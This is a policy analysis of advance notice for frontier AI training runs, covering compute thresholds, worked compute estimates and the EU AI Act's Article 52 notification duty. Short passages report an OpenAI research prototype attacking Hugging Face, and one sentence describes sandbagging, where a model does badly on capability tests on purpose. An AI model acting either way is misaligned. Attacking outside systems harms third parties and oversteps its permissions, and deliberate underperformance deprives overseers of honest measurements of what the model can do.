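Belfield (2024) estimated that international rules for frontier AI would need to cover five to ten companies. A much looser upper bound is the more than 30 AI companies that received information requests from the European Commission in the summer of 2026 (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Those requests also concerned transparency rules, so many of the recipients may never train a model near the largest scale. Even if all 30 had to report two runs a year, officials would receive only about one notice a week.

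The small number also supports a rival approach. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or their uses. If only a few companies matter, a government could supervise them all year instead of waiting for each to start a large run. This would suit the problems of July 2026 well. Anthropic's tests went wrong because of poor coordination with a contractor, and OpenAI's because of weaknesses in its research systems. A supervisor of the whole company could examine its contractor arrangements and research systems whichever model the company was testing.

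The two approaches are compatible, since a law for large developers could also require them to report each planned run. A supervisor would then know when to visit and what new model to expect. But a country that supervised developers closely would gain less from separate notices, because officials could ask the company what it planned to train.

### What officials could do with a notice

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that governments with timely information can make better decisions about how to regulate and can obtain the resources they need to act. Hadfield and colleagues expected registration to help civil servants enforce existing laws, such as export controls and restrictions on biological weapons, and build expertise for later rules. They also thought honest companies would mostly comply, so officials could give more attention to those that avoided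 registering.

Security is probably the best reason to notify governments before training starts. Belfield notes that companies may need help from intelligence agencies to protect their models from hostile states. They have to arrange that protection before the model becomes worth stealing, because better security cannot recover parameters that someone has already copied. A notice sent at release would be far too late, and one sent at the end of training might also be too late.

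None of this will happen if the agency lacks people to do it. When the American requirement was about to take effect in 2024, some people working with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was to write testing standards, said the institute lacked the money or expertise to do the job properly. The European AI Office also has limited staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigned for firm enforcement in Europe, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies developing the most capable models. Notices would help it identify those companies. A small team could read all the notices, but evaluating models takes much more work, so a government with too few evaluators would know that a powerful model was coming but be unable to test it.

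Another objection is that notice changes nothing if the government has no power to act on it. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, announced the American requirement in January 2024 without saying what the government might do with the information. Officials who can only read a notice must rely on persuasion if they dislike what they find, and a determined company can ignore them. Aguirre's view that much more needed to follow reporting reflects this weakness.

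Advance notice can be more useful where officials have other powers. The European AI Office can demand information from developers and, if the answers are inadequate, evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. Companies that refuse face fines, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Advance notice would help the office decide when to use these powers. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would allow the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", as WLRN reported. A compute figure could lead officials to ask questions before the danger became imminent, though it could never prove such a risk on its own.

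Without early information, governments can act only after something has gone wrong. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company had created a public nuisance and violated the state's unfair competition law. The state's attorney general said the attack was one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. A court may order better safeguards, but it cannot undo the intrusion. Advance notice would have let officials ask about safeguards earlier, though they would still have needed to know what to ask.

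### Whether notice would feed a race

Advance notification could also make developers move faster. If a developer learned that a competitor was about to begin a much larger run, it might start its own sooner and do less testing. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of strategic and commercial information among the risks of regulating compute. The early proposals tried to limit this danger by keeping the information secret. Hadfield and colleagues wanted a highly secure register, and *Frontier AI Regulation* said that governments must protect sensitive information from hostile actors.

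Even if notices stayed secret, the government receiving them could still join the race. Officials who read that a domestic company was planning an enormous run might offer it cheap electricity or public money, especially if they suspected a foreign rival of doing the same. But competitors can already see large data centres going up and hear about chip contracts, so from a leaked notice they would mainly learn the timing and size of a particular run. That might be enough to change a rival's schedule, but it would be unlikely to start a race that was not already happening.

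Notices might also help companies slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Each would want to know that the others were not starting larger runs in the meantime. A government that received notices from all four companies could compare their plans without passing on commercial details, but it would need some way to detect undeclared runs. It would also have to support a slowdown, and President Trump dismissed the executives' calls two days after Amodei published his.

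## How the computing threshold is set, counted in advance and outgrown

To send a notice before training starts, a developer has to work out how much compute the run will use. It can do this from the size of the model and its training data, or from the number of chips and how long they will run.

### Two ways to count

For a language model, the usual estimate from the design is:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

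Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. For each token, the software performs about two operations per parameter to predict it, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so for them *N* includes only those.

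The formula leaves out the operations a model uses to relate distant parts of a text to each other, which increase with the text's length. The omission is usually small. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, estimates the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8×10^25 FLOP with the simple formula and 4.06×10^25 with a detailed one.

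The estimate from hardware is:

*C* = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that training achieves. It is typically 20–60% for language models, because chips spend part of their time moving data or waiting for other calculations to finish. Peak speed depends on the number format. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit ones, so an engineer who assumes the wrong format will make an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two.

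For 23 models with enough published detail, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that developers report both figures and that regulators use their geometric mean, the square root of their product.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 4×10^11 active parameters on 4×10^13 tokens. Pre-training will take:

6 × (4×10^11) × (4×10^13) = 9.6×10^25 FLOP

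That is 4% below the 10^26 threshold. If post-training adds 10% more compute, the total is about 1.06×10^26 and the model exceeds the threshold.

The developer has 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, and expects 40% utilisation, so the cluster will perform 2×10^19 operations a second. It will reach 10^25 FLOP in just under 6 days, finish pre-training in about 56 days, and need about 58 days to reach 10^26 FLOP.

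An outsider who knew only that 50,000 such chips had been in use for 56 days could be confident that the run had passed 10^25 FLOP, but could not tell whether it had passed 10^26. The run would have used 4.8×10^25 FLOP at 20% utilisation and 1.4×10^26 at 60%.

### Which computation to include

Whether this developer has to notify depends on whether post-training counts. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. They argued that scaling laws describe the effect of pre-training compute, and that fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, usually took only about 1% as much compute. Developers and their customers also fine-tune the same model many times, so somebody would have to keep recalculating the total. If only pre-training counted, the developer in the example would not have to notify.

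The advice on what to count changed within a year. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model on post-training. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, recommended counting all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, but admitted they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

They would also count the computation used to generate training material tailored to the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4×10^13 operations, while learning from it took about 10^11. A regulator that counted only the learning step would miss more than 99% of the computation. Reinforcement learning for language models has a similar structure, since the model generates long trial answers and then learns from them.

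Text that another model has written is harder to classify. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to write it, because a developer can reuse the text for other models, just as it can reuse text written by people. The European Commission (2025) counts that compute unless the text is public, including the compute for samples that the developer discards. Including it can make a large difference. Suppose that a tenth of the training data in the example comes from another model of the same size, and that the developer keeps only the best tenth of what that model writes. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this step adds 3.2×10^25 FLOP. The total then passes 10^26 even without post-training.

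To limit paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let developers leave minor operations out of their detailed accounts if these made up less than 20% of the total. They reason that thresholds differ by factors of ten, so a 20% error rarely matters. That is true for most models, but the developer in the example could use the exemption to omit its post-training and stay below 10^26, unless the authority asked for the figure.

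### When a developer knows it will cross

A developer learns the size of its training run gradually. Erben and colleagues estimate that the developer knows the approximate parameter count and the ceiling on available compute 3–12 months before training. It refines the estimate with small-scale experiments 2–6 weeks before, and commits the chips to a final configuration in the last two weeks. They recommend requiring notice at this last stage, although their summary puts the first notice three to four weeks before training.

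With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the exact moment of crossing hardly matters. A developer planning to train for eight weeks on 50,000 chips knows months ahead that the run will cross the threshold, on the sixth day. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the same developer could honestly say on the first day that it planned to stop at 9.6×10^25. If the run went well and the engineers extended it by two and a half days, it would cross the threshold with almost no training left to report in advance.

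A law could deal with this by requiring notice as soon as the upper end of the developer's estimate passes the threshold. The European Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. Adding 30% to the pre-training figure in the example gives about 1.25×10^26, so the developer would have to notify before starting the run. Some developers would then report runs that ended below the threshold, but an unnecessary notice is a much smaller problem than a missed one.

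Continuous training is more awkward because a model that a developer keeps updating for years may have no start date or final configuration. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring developers to give notice when they commit to a programme that they expect to pass the threshold within a set period.

### Other possible triggers

Lawmakers could base the duty to notify on something other than training compute, such as the size of the developer's cluster. The American order of 2023 had rules for both training runs and clusters. The cluster rule applied to those that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits a second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

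The cluster in the worked example has a peak of 5×10^19 operations a second, half that limit, but could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in two months. If its chips were H100s and the owner used their 8-bit speed, it would be almost exactly at the limit. A rule on cluster size therefore has to specify the number format. The format matters much less for a rule on total operations.

Officials could learn about a cluster during its construction, well before any training run. But they would not know how the owner planned to use it, and big clusters serve customers as well as train models. A developer can also split a run across several sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

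Spending on research is a better guide to which companies matter because it includes experiments and post-training. Final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. But spending is hard to convert into operations. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and from this Epoch AI could conclude only that training took between 1.1×10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues cite a price of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, whereas Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives tens of millions of dollars for a model of that scale. The gap depends partly on which costs each estimate includes.

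The price of computing also falls. If a dollar buys 1.35 times as many operations each year, as Erben and colleagues assume, a fixed budget buys about two and a half times as many after three years. Officials also can't tell from an annual spending figure that a particular run is about to start.

Tests of what a model can do come closest to measuring danger, but they can be run only once a model exists. Scores can change with the wording of the questions, and a developer can train or instruct a model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Failing a test doesn't prove that a model lacks the skill, because the testers may not have found the right way to draw it out.

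| Trigger | When the developer knows | Covers well | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | Before training, from its plans | Runs near the largest scale | Small specialised models; gains from heavy use after training |
| Cluster size | When it orders or rents the chips | Capacity for large runs | Runs spread over several sites; the timing of a run |
| Research spending | From its budget and accounts | Companies that do a lot of experiments and post-training | Capable models made cheaply; the timing of a run |
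| Measured capability | After training, or partly during it | Dangerous skills in models of any size | Skills that testers fail to draw out; anything before training |

Training compute is the only one of these measures that lets officials know both that a particular run is coming and roughly how big it will be. That is a strong reason to use it for a duty to notify before training, even if another measure determines which companies the law covers.

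### How many models are over the line

The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP was close to the frontier when lawmakers negotiated it. Erben and colleagues think lawmakers probably chose it to cover the most advanced models of the time. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first known model above it, at an estimated 2.1×10^25 FLOP. The American order's threshold of 10^26 was higher than the compute used in any training run then known. Epoch AI believes xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to exceed it, in February 2025.

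Training compute at the frontier has since grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a threshold that matches the largest run today would be only a tenth of the largest run in about 17 months. Training Grok 4 took about 50 times the compute of the European threshold.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had placed 33 published models above 10^25 and found 22 others that might have been above it. Developers announced about two models above that level a month in 2024. If they have only kept up that pace, the total would now be close to 70. Forecasts by Erben and colleagues for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models.

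Only two of the 33, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, were above 10^26 FLOP. Claude Opus 4 was the less certain of the two, since Epoch AI thought it had probably used between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in a slow scenario and 80 in a fast one, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These projections date from May 2025, so the present number could be well above or below 30.

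The totals also depend on what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one, because the company made R1 by training V3 further. A law that treated every substantial update as a new model would produce many more notices. Epoch AI can also include only announced models, so its figures leave out internal prototypes, which are among the models officials would most like to hear about.

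The number of companies grows more slowly than the number of models, but it can still exceed what lawmakers planned for. In the EU's code of practice for AI developers, the safety chapter's drafters said they had assumed it would apply to only 5–15 companies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. They warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon stop matching that assumption.

### Whether compute identifies dangerous models

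In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker published the best-known critique of these rules, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. As Erben and colleagues summarise it, Hooker argued that compute was becoming a worse guide to ability because small models increasingly outperformed larger ones. She also argued that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 had a clear scientific basis, and that any fixed number would soon be out of date. In her view, the rules also ignored better data and training methods and didn't explain how to count operations in newer kinds of model.

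Hooker was right about the last point, at least for the 10^25 threshold. Regulators have since answered some of the questions about counting. Whether compute predicts danger is still disputed, and that question matters more than the others.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misunderstood the purpose of thresholds, which they said should serve only as a first filter. This answers the worry about harmless models above the threshold, because their developers lose little by sending a notice. It is less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold, because officials may never hear about them and so never test them. Heim and Koessler accept that such models could exist and say that other laws would deal with part of the problem.

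Biology is one example. In 2025, Epoch AI searched for biological models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and found none. A specialised model that helped someone design a pathogen could be dangerous at a small fraction of that scale.

#### Better algorithms

General-purpose models may also fall below the threshold as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given result keeps falling at the rate Epoch AI estimates, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take less than 10^25 in about two years. Because that rate is uncertain, the drop could take anywhere from 15 months to a little over three years.

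Targeted training can improve a single skill even faster. Erben and colleagues describe a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of its original compute. Small models like this seem to lack the broad reasoning ability of large ones, but a person planning an attack may need only one skill.

The leading developers have mostly used better algorithms to make stronger models, not to use less compute, so the newest general abilities still tend to appear first in very large runs. A threshold can therefore give officials early warning of a new ability, but they cannot use it to track everyone who acquires that ability two years later.

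#### Reinforcement learning

A law can include post-training in the count, so post-training is less of a problem than it first appears. If the developer in the worked example uses a further 2×10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total rises by that amount.

Suppose a model has already crossed the threshold, and extra training a year later makes it much better at hacking. The developer sent its notice before the original run, so officials won't be told about the later training unless the law requires that too. The International AI Safety Report finds that progress comes increasingly from post-training, which makes this gap more serious. A law could close part of the gap by requiring another notice whenever a developer plans to add a set amount of compute.

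Training methods that use little compute would still fall below the threshold. AllenAI, an American research institute, used about 5×10^20 FLOP to train its Tülu 405B model on pairs of better and worse answers, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model. The average test score rose slightly, from 58.2 to 61.2. No sensible threshold for extra training would catch a step that used so little compute, even if it had improved one dangerous skill far more than the average.

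Erben and colleagues thought compute thresholds would become useless as an early warning if developers stopped making larger base models and relied on post-training that takes little compute. They saw no sign of this shift in 2025. Leading developers have continued to buy far more compute since then, but part of it now goes to using models rather than training them.

#### Compute spent on using a model

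A model can often do better if it works on a problem for longer, or if it writes many answers and picks the best. This doesn't change its parameters, so it doesn't add to its training compute. A developer could train a model just below the threshold and then get much better results by using a lot of compute each time the model runs.

Of two companies with identical models, the one with the larger cluster could also do far more with its model, whether for research or a cyberattack. Generating one token with the model in the worked example takes about 8×10^11 operations. Even at 10% utilisation, the 50,000 chips that trained it could generate about 6 million tokens a second, enough for some 60,000 copies writing 100 tokens a second each.

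According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Erben and colleagues leave such use out of their proposed threshold because, they argue, it happens downstream, after the developer has finished the model. That makes sense for a model that thousands of businesses run for their own purposes, but less so when the developer is itself the heaviest user. OpenAI was running its own models when they attacked Hugging Face. Rules on cluster size or on the developer as a whole would deal with a developer's own use better than a lower training threshold.

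#### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student can gain much of the teacher's ability with far less compute.

Whether a student model crosses the European threshold can depend on which compute is counted. For example, training a student with 4×10^10 active parameters, a tenth of the teacher's, on 10^13 tokens uses 2.4×10^24 FLOP. If the teacher also processes every token, that adds 8×10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.04×10^25, just above the threshold. Erben and colleagues would count the teacher's compute during distillation. Neither they nor the European Commission would count the compute that originally trained the teacher. Counting it would put almost every student of a frontier model over the threshold.

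Leaving out the teacher's operations is reasonable, since otherwise officials would receive notices about thousands of small models. But it means they can learn about a student only indirectly. If they already know about the teacher, they can guess what its students might do, though they will have less information if the teacher is foreign. If the teacher is a competitor's model offered over the internet, even the student's developer cannot know how many operations the teacher used.

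#### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, because its developer has published its parameters, or weights. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model at hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had 6–7 months earlier.

Such a short lag weakens any policy that relies on keeping an ability inside a few companies. Some open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 405B, are above the European threshold, so officials may know about the original run. But a small group can train such a model further with very little compute. Counting the original run's compute toward each modified version would bring hobbyists under the law, but if it weren't counted, nobody would have to report a version adapted for attacks.

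If the aim is to prepare, though, the lag is a reason for early notice. Notice on the first day of a run might give officials about eight months before release. If an open-weight model with equal hacking ability followed six months after release, they would have about 14 months before anyone could download it. Without notice, they would have only those six months, plus any time gained by testing the closed model before release.

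### What a new threshold can and cannot fix

Raising the threshold reduces the number of notices. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, to cover only the 10–20 most advanced models. Since frontier compute doubles about every six months, each review would have to set a threshold high enough to last until the next one.

France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review, but the Commission had not committed to a change by April 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

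A threshold could instead move automatically. Erben and colleagues suggest, as one option, setting it at a tenth of the largest known run. That would be 5×10^25, based on the public estimate for Grok 4. Developers would find it harder to plan around a moving threshold, and they might time their announcements to influence it. Public estimates also go out of date when companies stop disclosing compute. An authority that received confidential notices would have better information, unless it had raised the threshold so far that developers no longer had to send them.

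Whether officials should raise or lower the threshold over time depends on its purpose. If they want to hear about the next generation of models, they should raise it as the most advanced models use more computing power. If they want to hear about every model with a certain dangerous ability, they should lower it as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach that ability. A single threshold therefore cannot serve both purposes for long. Heim and Koessler point out that society may also become better at defending itself against an ability, which would be a reason to raise the threshold again.

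Lowering the threshold is also an inefficient way to find dangerous small models. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, compared with about 30 above 10^25. Lowering the threshold a hundredfold would have covered about ten times as many known models, most of them probably harmless, and still missed a student model or an adapted model trained with less compute.

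For these cases, an authority needs a way to act on evidence about a particular model, whatever its training compute. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can use that power only once someone has noticed the model, which will usually be after its training has finished.

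## The European Union's duty to notify

The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of each general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) with "systemic risk". Article 51 defines this class of models, and Article 52 sets out the duty to notify as part of the procedure for classifying them. Developers of models in the class must also test them, reduce the risks they pose, report serious incidents and protect them from theft.

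### From the threshold to the notice

A model belongs to the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure these before training, so Article 51 adds a presumption based on compute. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total counts as having high-impact capabilities unless the Commission accepts evidence that it doesn't.

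Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met". The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets or will meet the requirement.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law is best known for postponing rules on high-risk AI systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Omnibus did not change Article 52. The European Commission's *Article 52* reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which would label any passage the Omnibus had added or amended, and it has no such labels. Article 51 also appears unchanged, since Eduverse's *General-purpose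 AI models* copies it from the same consolidated text and it still opens with the test of high-impact capabilities.

### When the notice falls due

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give its interpretation of these articles. They don't bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

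According to the Act's preamble, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, training takes considerable planning, including the advance allocation of computing power. A developer can therefore know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. Under the guidelines, the developer should estimate the total compute before starting the main pre-training run, since the planning comes before that run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is lower, the developer must track the compute it uses and expects to use, and notify the Commission if the total is going to pass the threshold.

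Under the guidelines, notice may be due once a developer can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the requirement. The guidelines don't give a probability for "reasonably likely", so two developers with the same plans could reach different conclusions about when their two weeks to notify began.

The difference can amount to months. The developer with 50,000 chips, for example, will pre-train its model for 56 days and use 9.6×10^25 FLOP. If it decides the approximate size of the run three months ahead and accepts that it knew then that the run would pass the threshold, the Commission will hear about the run at least ten weeks before it starts. If the developer claims to know only on the first day of training, when the configuration is final, it could send the notice on day 14, eight days after passing the threshold and with a quarter of the pre-training done.

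The same cluster could complete a smaller run, of 1.1×10^25 FLOP, in less than a week, so a notice sent on the last day of the two-week limit could arrive after training had ended. The requirement to notify "without delay" should prevent this, but it would be hard to fault a developer that used the full two weeks.

### What the notice contains and what counts

Under the guidelines, a notification should contain two main items, the training run's expected compute to two significant figures and a description of how the developer estimated it. The guidelines do not mention the start date, the location of the cluster or the plans for testing.

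The guidelines allow an error of 30%, so a company could honestly estimate 9×10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, for a run that ended at 1.17×10^25. This is one reason the European Commission also wants developers to monitor their compute use during training.

All operations count equally, whatever the number format, so a developer cannot reduce the total by giving less weight to low-precision arithmetic. A developer that combines the parameters of existing models must include the compute that went into each of them. Merging two separately trained models of 6×10^24 FLOP each would therefore produce a model above the threshold with hardly any new computation.

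When counting compute, developers can leave out tests of the finished model, failed experiments, research that only teaches their staff something, and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning. These exclusions keep the count close to the compute that went into the model itself, but they also mean that much of what a leading developer does with its chips may never appear in a notice.

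### Further training and modified models

Under the guidelines, a model's life begins with its main pre-training run. Anything its developer does to it afterwards, before or after release, adds to its total compute and does not create a new model. A developer that uses 8×10^24 FLOP in pre-training must therefore notify if later reinforcement learning will take the total past 10^25.

Article 52 doesn't clearly require a second notice before further training of a model that is already above the threshold. The developer must still continuously assess and reduce the model's risks, so officials may learn about the new training by other means, but probably not before it happens.

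A company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the result if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the new version is presumed to belong there too, and the modifying company must notify the Commission.

For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original compute is about 1.3×10^25 FLOP. When AllenAI trained the model further on paired answers to make its Tülu version, that training used roughly 25,000 times less compute. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and says it is mainly meant for the future. The criterion spares small companies and researchers a heavy burden, but it will miss most attempts to give an open-weight model a dangerous skill.

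If a company modifying a systemic-risk model doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the limit becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP, or 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Oddly, a company modifying a model the size of Grok 4 would have to use about 1.7×10^26 FLOP before the duty applied if it knew the original figure, but only a fiftieth of that if it didn't.

### When the developer disagrees or says nothing

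A developer can submit arguments with its notice to show that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof and may use test results or, if the model isn't finished, forecasts of those results based on smaller runs. Planned safeguards don't help its case, because the European Commission regards a model with good safeguards as still having risks to manage.

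The developer must meet its obligations while the Commission considers the arguments, and Article 52 sets no deadline for a decision. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra obligations end, but the developer must notify again if the facts change substantially.

This procedure could become more important as training runs grow. The compute threshold is fixed, but according to the guidelines, the standard for "the most advanced models" will rise. A new model trained with 2×10^25 FLOP would have used only 4% of the estimated compute of Grok 4. Its developer would still have to notify, but could make a fairly strong case that the model is not among the most advanced.

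If a developer sends no notice, the Commission may itself place the model in the class and fine the company. The obligations then apply from the moment the model met the requirement, so withholding notice does not delay them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but the obligations then begin only when it informs the developer. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

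Officials must know about a model before they can designate it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, a scientific panel can formally alert the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, to models that may belong in the class. The panel has 60 independent experts and had held its first meeting by the end of July 2026, The Brussels Times reported. Outside experts can examine a released model, but they are unlikely to discover a training run that its developer has kept secret.

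### Models that may never reach the European market

A company might train a model with 10^26 FLOP purely for research and not intend to offer it to anyone. This is realistic, since OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 52 also puts the duty to notify on a "provider", which the Act defines as someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. The amended Act still applies to model providers only if they place models on the EU market, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The company in this example therefore probably does not have to notify the Commission, however large the model is.

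Read literally, the research exception would also cover a commercial model during training, since every model is under development before its release. Article 52's reference to a requirement that "will be met" would then apply to very little. The Commission rejects that reading. In its guidelines, it expected companies that were training or planning to train such a model "with a view to placing the model on the market" to notify by mid-August 2025. Whether a company has to report a run therefore depends on what it intends to do with the model.

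Neither the Act nor the guidelines explain what happens if a developer hasn't decided whether to release a model. If it decides only after training, it could argue that the two weeks begin with that decision. Officials who suspected that the developer had planned a release all along would need internal documents to prove it.

A company might also plan to release a model only outside Europe. If a customer abroad then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the original developer is responsible for the model unless it has clearly excluded the European market. If it has, the customer becomes responsible and would have to give the notice, even though it had no part in the training and may know little about it.

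Internal use is harder to classify. The guidelines treat a model as being on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is "essential for providing a product or service to third parties", or in a way that affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that checks every answer a chatbot gives to European customers would probably qualify. A model that writes most of the chatbot's code is less clear-cut, because the company could say that its engineers can work without it. The European Commission says it will assess such cases individually. Staff at the leading developers now rely heavily on unreleased models, so whether officials are notified of some of the most capable ones could depend on the meaning of "essential".

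A large model could also go unreported through distillation. If a company uses an internal teacher model to train a smaller student for sale, the compute used to train the teacher doesn't count towards the student's total. The student could fall below the threshold while the teacher, at 10^26 FLOP or more, remained a research model. The Commission might argue that the teacher was essential to the product, but the guidelines don't address this.

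The answer may also depend on how the company made its prototype, even though the danger to outsiders could be the same either way. If it trained a released model further, the guidelines would treat the prototype as part of that model's lifecycle, and the company would still have to assess the model's risks. If it trained the prototype from scratch for research, the Act may not cover it at all.

### How close this comes to advance notice

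The European duty works as advance notification when a company plans a very large run well ahead, intends to sell the model in the EU and reports as soon as it has an estimate of the compute. This probably describes most frontier runs, because the leading developers sell in Europe and now train so far above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP that there is little doubt they will cross it.

In other respects the duty is weaker than even a requirement to send a notice before starting. There is no waiting period, and a developer may begin training before notifying the Commission, as long as it sends the notice within the two weeks. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines provide for the Commission to decide whether training may proceed. The Commission can demand information, evaluate the model and require measures to reduce risks, including withdrawal from the market. An order to reduce a risk might in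 practice interrupt a run.

The notice has these weaknesses because it is meant to identify models that must meet further obligations. A compute figure is enough for that, and a two-week delay rarely matters. A government that wanted time to prepare would also want to know when the run would start and finish, and to be told about models intended for internal use.

The European Commission might learn much more than a notice contains through informal contact, since the guidelines encourage developers to cooperate closely with the AI Office during training. But this cooperation is voluntary, and a company with something to hide would be the least likely to take part.

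### Notices and enforcement since August 2025

The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. From that date, the Commission could classify models and rule on developers' objections, but it could not fine developers for another year. Developers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers send their notices through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

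Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must still give notice, because the code covers other articles of the Act. Soares reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the code and Meta had not, but all three have the same duty to notify.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission appears to have published neither the list nor a count of the notices received. In an online answer about its enforcement powers, it says that the AI Office has "received information" from developers since 2025 and held technical discussions with them.

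At the 2024 pace of about two models a month above the threshold, developers would have released roughly 30 since the duty took effect, though not necessarily all in Europe. Without a public record, outsiders can't check whether the Commission received a notice for each. They also can't tell whether notices usually arrive before training, during it or shortly before release, so they don't know whether the duty gives officials much warning.

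Since 2 August 2026, a company that fails to notify has risked a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is a serious threat to a large technology company, but a well-funded start-up with almost no revenue would face a maximum of €15 million, a few per cent of the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in Europe. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Borak had already reported the requests on 26 August. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September without naming the recipients, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

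One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. According to Mondaq, the other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Mätzler adds that the office expected companies to have checked whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk. This could reveal that a company had failed to give notice, but published accounts don't mention any questions about planned training runs.

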